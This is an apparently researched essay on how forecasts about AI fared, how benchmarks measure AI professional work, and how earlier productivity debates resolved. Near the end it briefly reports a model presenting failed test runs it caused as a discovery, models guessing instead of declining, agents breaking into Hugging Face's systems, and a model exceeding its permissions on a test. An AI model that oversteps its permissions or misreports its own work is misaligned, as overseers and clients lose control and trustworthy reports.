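In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that people do easily and computers do badly. The driver has to judge the size, position and likely danger of cars, lights, trees and a traffic policeman all at once. In the passage, which the blog Memex quotes, they wrote that putting the knowledge this takes into software was "at present enormously difficult" and that computers "cannot easily substitute for humans" in jobs like driving.

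The claim became stronger as others repeated it. *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, an index of passages that mention the pair, includes two retellings from books by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. One says that Levy and Murnane's book asserts that driving in traffic "is not automatable", and the other says their research concludes that driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future". *Is Your Job About To Disappear*, a summary posted by a reader in 2017, says that two economists had written that driverless cars "couldn't execute a left turn against oncoming traffic".

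The statement was true with the words "at present" left in. It was still partly true nine years later, when Levy and Murnane (2013), in *Dancing with Robots*, responded to Google's experimental car. They noted that the car relied on hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and on a human driver for emergencies. They also gave an example of what it lacked. If a softball rolls into the street, an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it, while a collision sensor detects only a small, harmless object. Google's cars had by then driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, according to Memex, but the project's own engineers thought that a car would make a major mistake about every 50,000 miles on freeways if no human intervened.

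Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs robotaxis in ten American cities and has logged more than 200 million miles, according to Freakonomics Radio. Levy and Murnane's description of 2004 has therefore gone out of date rather than failed. Other examples in their 2013 paper have also gone out of date. They asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether a dog could jump over a house, and got a list of kennels. Any current chatbot can answer that question. They also listed writing a convincing legal brief as work that computers could not do, but they labelled the list "today" and headed the discussion "What Computers Don't Do (Yet)".

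People who thought the difficulty of automating driving was permanent were wrong, but so were the companies that expected to overcome it in a few years. In September 2016 Ford said that autonomous vehicles might make up 20% of its American sales by the end of the decade, according to Wolf Street's *Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution to Wipe Out 4 Million Jobs* (2016), but it was selling none by then. More than 30 companies were working on the technology when Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) appeared, and the most optimistic of them expected driverless cars to be in regular use within three to five years. Five years later, driverless taxis in America were running only in parts of a few cities.

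Early success had misled them. Google's founders first asked their engineers for 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year, and then for ten difficult 100-mile routes without the driver touching the wheel or the brakes, which took another year and a half. The engineers could retry a route after a failure, but a taxi has to succeed on its first attempt, in any weather and with passengers inside, and it will meet situations that none of the test routes contained. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that such rare situations would delay cars at levels 4 and 5 for "a very long time". (A level 4 car drives itself within a limited area or in certain conditions, and a level 5 car does so anywhere.) He was closer than Ford, though "a very long time" is too vague to score. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, and LeCun pointed out in October 2026 that there was still no car that drives itself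 everywhere.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years. The fuller text in MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near* includes a qualification that most people who quote him leave out: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that neither of the two leading AI researchers on stage with him objected.

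This prediction has also changed as people have retold it. A young radiologist wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had predicted his job "would be obsolete by now". AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes a forecast that AI would do everything radiologists do. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), he said he had predicted that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" after about five years.

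These versions of the prediction differ a lot. A program could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals still paid radiologists to read them, and radiologists could stop reading scans and still have plenty of other work, because reading scans is one task in their job. The version Hinton gave in 2016 failed in 2021, and the ten years he mentioned as a fallback have also passed. He has since said that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings*. That would put the date around 2031, so the revised forecast can't be judged yet.

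Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which had its own consequences. Training a radiologist takes many years. A doctor writing in The New Republic was in his third year of college when Hinton spoke, and only in the second year of his residency eight years later. A student who followed the advice in 2016 would have given up a profession that Gans found thriving almost a decade later. Hinton's expertise was in neural networks, but to justify the advice he needed to be right about the whole job and about when hospitals would change how they staff it.

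### Why lists of bad predictions mislead

Stories like these can support either side, depending on which ones a writer picks. Suppose that experts make 1,000 predictions about AI and 950 come true. The 50 failures are enough to fill a book of embarrassing quotations. The book would look the same if 500 had failed, because readers never see the predictions that came true. A list of famous errors therefore doesn't show how often experts are wrong. It also favours the most confident statements, since few people collect quotations from those who said that something was hard to judge. Retellings also tend to drop the dates and qualifications, as the examples above show.

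A forecasting panel avoids most of this because the organisers write the questions, set the deadlines and record every answer before anyone knows the outcome. Correct but boring forecasts then count as much as spectacular mistakes. The organisers still choose the questions, though. If most of them are about test scores, the results show how well people predict test scores, which may not tell us much about the economy. Several questions can also depend on the same development, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

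### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The largest test of AI forecasts over several years is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts. For AI, it covers three standard tests for language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

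| AI measure | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual outcome | Probability domain experts gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Here, all four events happened despite being rated unlikely. Any general improvement in language models raises all the scores together, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, than four separate ones. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, and the experts'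 forecasts about 1 in 500.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000. So general pessimism about new technology does not explain why the participants underestimated AI.

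The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions that each group answered in its field. But neither superforecasters nor experts, taken individually, beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The success of such rules may also help to explain the superforecasters' low numbers on AI, because their record is in geopolitics, where forecasts of little change are often right. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in a given year, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

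The tournament is less useful for judging forecasts about the distant future. Participants who did well on the early questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks. Some of the AI forecasts cannot be scored until 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

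### Forecasts by people who expected rapid progress

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and another forecasting group.

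| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
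| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the five benchmarks, but too low on Cybench and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents had an easier job than the tournament's participants because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of about three. Some starting values were also out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so the forecast of 40% predicted a smaller increase than it seems to.

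Being right about where AI is heading apparently does not explain why these people did well. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. As Epoch AI points out, a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are little help in predicting when AI will replace human work.

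The largest error was in the forecast of annualised revenue, which is a company's current rate of sales projected over a year. The actual figure was almost double the forecast. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024 instead of December. Many respondents assumed that revenue would at most triple in a year, which would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times, so a group that was more optimistic about AI than almost anyone still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

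That is evidence against the view that AI does well only on tests. It doesn't show how much AI adds to the economy, though. Customers may pay for tools they later abandon, and $30 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of American GDP. The same respondents also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did, partly because some of them thought AI would visibly disrupt the job market in 2025.

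### What forecasters expect now

People who publish their own dates for AGI have revised them in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows them bringing their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, and mostly pushing them back in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting AGI early, also shortened its forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These reversals are mildly reassuring, because someone who revises a forecast in the same direction year after year is reacting too slowly if the next revision can be predicted.

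The best current evidence from a fixed panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, in which the median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. If AGI arrives this century, the experts think it is as likely to come after 2065 as by 2039. The 2022 tournament underestimated AI, but it asked about test scores, while the panel's definition of AGI covers nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation. Hinton and the carmakers expected changes in whole jobs and industries too soon, so past errors don't all suggest that the panel's dates should be earlier.

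The panel has come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large that effect would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century". Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals' answers barely changed.

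Superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than experts were in 2022, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than experts do. One such question is about the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expects it to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

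## How well does AI do complex professional work today?

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, yet they failed most of the freelance projects that researchers gave them. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore each cite scores that support their view. The main tests differ a lot in what the system had to work with and what counted as success, so a score means little unless one knows both.

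### Software tasks

METR's time horizon, on which Mythos did so well in May, starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

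Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* is the agent's horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people.

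METR added no newer model between May and August 2026, and its tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well. It warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

METR's data also bear on the argument that small errors compound over long jobs. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were random, it would have had mixed results on most of these tasks. GPT-5's success evidently depended on the particular task at least as much as on luck.

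These tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score the answer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code might need far less than three hours for a "three-hour" task.

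### Desk work with full instructions

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, tests professional work in many more fields. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including film editors and real estate brokers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation then read the request and reference files and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

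The GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time, so parity begins at roughly 50%. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores predate the strongest models of autumn 2026. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

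People often confuse GDPval with GDPval-AA, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that rates models against each other and doesn't measure how they compare with people. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scores 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons with the lower-rated model.

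GDPval has some weaknesses as a measure of quality. Experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so their judgements evidently depend partly on taste. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because graders may have recognised some models by their style and Grok's work occasionally included its name. A win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, although the difference would matter to an employer. OpenAI built the test and competes in it, but a rival's model won the first round, which suggests that the design didn't favour OpenAI's own models.

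The bigger limitation is that Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks from GDPval that need extensive tacit knowledge, private personal data, specialist company software or conversations with other people. They also put all the context in the request and allowed one attempt with no questions. When they gave a model less context, it did worse. A test like this would give the solicitor's AI perfect instructions for the lease, but would not check whether it would have noticed the mortgage. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that progress on such tests should go along with real usefulness, but that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession.

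### Finished freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, most of them freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and the median one took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

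In the first round, in October 2025, Manus scored highest, with 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One submission was an eight-second video for a project that required eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the design of the house changed from one view to the next. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

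The best result had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, but the researchers had also changed how they ran the test. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the spending limit for the first round, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the later details.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | Mostly OpenHands or a set-up by Scale AI | Claude Code or Codex, with a desktop of more than 30 professional programs |
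| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Review before submission | No separate reviewer | A second AI agent plays a demanding client and sends the work back |
| Best result | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a slightly higher initial figure of 16.1%, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects. It would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

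No one can say exactly how much of the rise came from better models, because the Center for AI Safety published no scores for the older models in the new set-up. Better models clearly account for some of it, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same software, about half Fable 5's score. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more to run, and the organisers set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish. Using Fable 5's full $150 budget would save little on a job worth the median $200, but a lot on one worth the mean $633.

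Even the best work in July had obvious faults. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier models' designs, but evaluators who looked closely found faults in the prongs that hold the stone. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects in detail and judges that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

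Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which makes the index easier than real freelancing. They also left out back-end programming, which AI does fairly well, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. They tested only AI agents, so no one knows how often a second freelancer would match the first. That rate is surely well above 16%, but it is below 100%.

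### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's work, on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant context and use the organisation's tools, and Epoch marked the results against the requirements it sets for employees. In October 2026, the best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average.

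A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. The missing requirements also tend to be the hard ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart where a human designer had drawn a simple one, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

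*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for employees. The average slightly understates what AI can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks when AI masters them will always make AI look unready. But the staff regularly do the remaining tasks, and newer models haven't mastered those either.

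Other tests of specialist work give even lower scores. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had physicians, lawyers, bankers and other professionals write 100 tasks that start from long documents, such as loan agreements and wiring diagrams. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on these tasks, compared with 94.6% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on specialist tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. But people who build a new test have an incentive to pick tasks that current models fail, and without a professional's score on the same tasks, we can't tell from the 12% whether AI is far below human level.

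### Mathematics and medicine

The clearest evidence of high ability in AI comes from research mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, announced two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that limit to 240. GPT-6 Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes that no one had improved in more than 80 years.

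OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves concentrate. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), they found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. Few professional mathematicians ever prove anything this important, so AI did better than human level on this problem.

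A list of theorems leaves out the problems on which the models got nowhere, so scores on a fixed set of problems are a useful check. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that test, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83%, so their success is not due to luck on a few problems.

In medicine, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and in the other, radiologists worked with AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain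 that difference. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

This evidence is stronger than a benchmark in one way, because the work was real and the patients' later diagnoses showed who had been right. But the trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it doesn't show that AI can read mammograms alone. The result fits Hinton's correction to his forecast, since AI took over much of one task while radiologists kept the job.

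### Why a system can prove a theorem and fail a commission

The most important difference is that a computer can check a proof. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a checker picks out any correct one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Without a checker, the model has to submit a single attempt, and its chance stays at 1%. A reliable checker also makes reinforcement learning easier.

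No program can check a ring design in this way. The Center for AI Safety tried to build an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. It tuned the judge to agree with human evaluators on older models' work, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress. But an agent that relies on a judge like this to choose among its own attempts will often submit bad work.

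One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge goes wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures and a floor plan of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to inspect the model in 3D software to notice this, and agents are weak at operating such software. An agent that can't see these flaws in someone else's file also can't find and fix them in its own.

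Some errors in the files AI models produce occur because the models don't look at their finished work. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work by viewing it as images, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, but the rate of serious formatting errors in its slides fell only from 86% to 64%. Newer models are better at using a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on a test of tasks in ordinary desktop software, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long.

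Context also matters. A mathematician can usually state an open problem completely in a page or two, and everything else a solver needs is in the published literature. But a client who wants an advertisement to "build trust" has not said how, so a human designer relies on years of seeing what clients reject. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples.

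But checkable results and clear instructions can't explain all of the unevenness, because it also appears within technical fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record on mathematics tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although it led the test overall. Developers choose what to train a model on, and two models of similar general ability can end up with different strengths.

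Outside software, the length of a job explains little about whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate does not fall as jobs take people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art or programming jobs that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game. An employer therefore can't use METR's time horizon to determine which jobs in a design studio AI could take over.

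### Guessing and overstepping

Clients depend on professionals to say when they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures how often AI models give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gets 20% of all questions wrong and declines to answer the other 20%.

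*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a guessing rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, 14 percentage points higher than for an earlier Opus model, so a more capable model can guess more. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both from Google. This range suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not an unavoidable fault of language models. However, a low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that always declined to answer would score zero.

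Wrong guesses do little harm in mathematics, because the checker rejects them. In a legal opinion or a medical summary, a person has to find them, and a reader who must check every sentence may save little time. GPT-6 Astra's "discovery" about its failed test runs was such a wrong guess, and only a person who knew how the experiment worked could notice it.

Employers also need a system that stays within its instructions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the behaviour that worried Acemoglu, but OpenAI designed the test around one kind of incident, and an agent can overstep in many other ways.

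### Which sceptical claims survive

AI can do high-level intellectual work, and the mathematical results alone show this. It can also match experienced professionals on substantial desk work. On GDPval's tasks, experts rated the best models' work at least as good as a professional's more than 80% of the time. That meets the definition of human level for most of those tasks. People who still say that AI can only handle routine work are relying on evidence from 2025 or earlier.

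The evidence better supports sceptics' claim that AI can't reliably deliver whole projects without supervision. The best agent failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects in July 2026, and in November no model met Epoch's standard for its employees. The freelance result needs updating, since it came before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and the best score had risen about sixfold in nine months. These tests also don't come close to refuting the claim that AI can't yet replace most professionals, because they barely cover work with clients and colleagues or responsibility for mistakes, and they leave out physical work.

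None of this shows that AI will never do complex professional work at human level. Epoch's researchers could name tasks that AI failed in October, but they had already removed one from the test because AI had learned to do it. To defend a permanent limit, a sceptic would have to name a task and explain why more training, better tools or a better checker would not help. The failures in these tests mostly look like problems that developers can work on, such as failing to open files properly, ask the client a question or admit ignorance. How quickly developers will fix them is uncertain, and a firm deciding this year whether to let an agent work alone has good reason to keep someone checking its work.

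## How did earlier predictions that a technology would hardly matter turn out?

The sceptics also claim that AI will change the economy little. AI optimists like to warn them by citing three economists who doubted the importance of earlier technologies. Robert Solow correctly described the figures of his time, Paul Krugman made a forecast that proved wrong, and Robert Gordon has so far been more right than wrong.

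### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 Solow, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year, wrote in The New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". (The blog Stand-Up Economist tracked down the original.) He was right about the statistics. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Yet businesses were buying computers throughout the second period.

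Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations for why computers seemed to have little effect on productivity. One was that computers weren't really everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the economy's capital. If income from computers is 1% of national income, for example, a 20% increase in businesses' stock of computers over a year adds only about 0.2% to output.

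Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and averaged nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to an essay by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, in an interview with Krugman (2025) titled *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, gave the internet some of the credit but gave more to the large software systems, from companies such as SAP, that firms used to manage supply chains and customers. Solow changed his mind and told The New York Times that computers were now visible in the statistics.

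The boom proved wrong anyone who took Solow's remark to mean that computers would never matter, although the data would have seemed to support them for eight or nine years. Solow himself had not made a forecast, so the boom didn't contradict him.

### Krugman and the fax machine

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, published in the technology magazine Red Herring, Krugman (1998) predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

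Krugman also predicted in the same article that productivity would drop sharply in 1998 and that the good figures for 1997 would prove to be a blip. The productivity boom was then about two years old and would last more than five more years. He was not unusual in missing it, since economists recognised the surge only when it was well under way, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*. But the economist David Henderson had done better in the same magazine nine months earlier. He pointed to cash machines and to professionals who no longer needed a secretary to retype their memos, and argued that if such gains didn't appear in the government's data, the data might be wrong, as he recounts on Econlib (2014).

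Krugman's later accounts of the fax machine remark have varied. In 2013 he said it came from a playful piece for The New York Times Magazine, written as if looking back from 2098. Snopes found he had written such a piece, but in 1996 and without the passage about the fax machine. He then told Snopes that he couldn't remember the Red Herring article, must have "tossed it off quickly", and had been wrong. He had also said in a 2014 interview that he greatly underestimated the economic impact of information technology.

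In a 2023 column, however, Krugman defended part of the prediction. He admitted he was wrong that the internet would peter out, but he compared growth in labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) across successive 25-year periods and found no great boom after the internet arrived. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* makes a similar distinction. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that the internet was surely part of the boom already under way in 1998. He also cites studies that found consumers gained a lot from online shopping and households from good internet access.

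Smith is right about Krugman's original forecast, because even a modest boom that ended after ten years was worth far more than the fax machine. Krugman's defence works only if one compares the internet with electricity or the washing machine, but that is a different claim, which Robert Gordon had been making all along.

### Gordon and the great inventions

Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000 that computers and the internet could not match the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to the CFA Institute's summary (2001), he argued that productivity growth had improved in a few narrow sectors and worsened elsewhere. He also argued that extra computing power was bringing smaller and smaller benefits, mainly because people have limited time to spend at a computer.

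Gordon's 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, extended the comparison to everything invented since 1940. In an earlier paper, he offered readers a choice between keeping running water and indoor toilets but no gadget invented after 2002, and having all the new gadgets but fetching their water from outside. Few people would give up the plumbing. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps are minor "compared to the difference it made to have trucks instead of horses". He applies the same reasoning to AI, which he expects to raise productivity, but not as electricity did.

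For the first few years after Gordon's article, productivity kept growing fast and he looked wrong. Then the boom faded, and growth fell to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, even as smartphones and fast home internet spread. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that the computer age produced the only burst of productivity growth since the slowdown of the 1970s.

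One objection is that the statistics miss much of what the internet provides. GDP leaves out most free goods and services, so the benefits of Wikipedia, online maps and free video hardly count. Brynjolfsson estimates that these benefits are worth trillions of dollars. But GDP also missed most of the value of clean water and vaccines, so the objection strengthens the case for the internet's importance only if the statistics miss more now than they used to. Krugman doubts that they do, and Brynjolfsson himself told him that mismeasurement is probably not the main explanation for the slowdown.

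A better objection comes from Gordon's own later work. Gordon and Sayed (2024) report that output per hour grew 1.1% a year in 2010–2019, the slowest decade on record. They attribute much of this weakness to the preceding recession. Firms laid off so many people in 2008 and 2009 that output per hour jumped, and hiring them back held growth down for years. They calculate that growth would have been 1.9% a year without this effect. The slow decade is therefore weaker evidence about the value of digital inventions than it seems.

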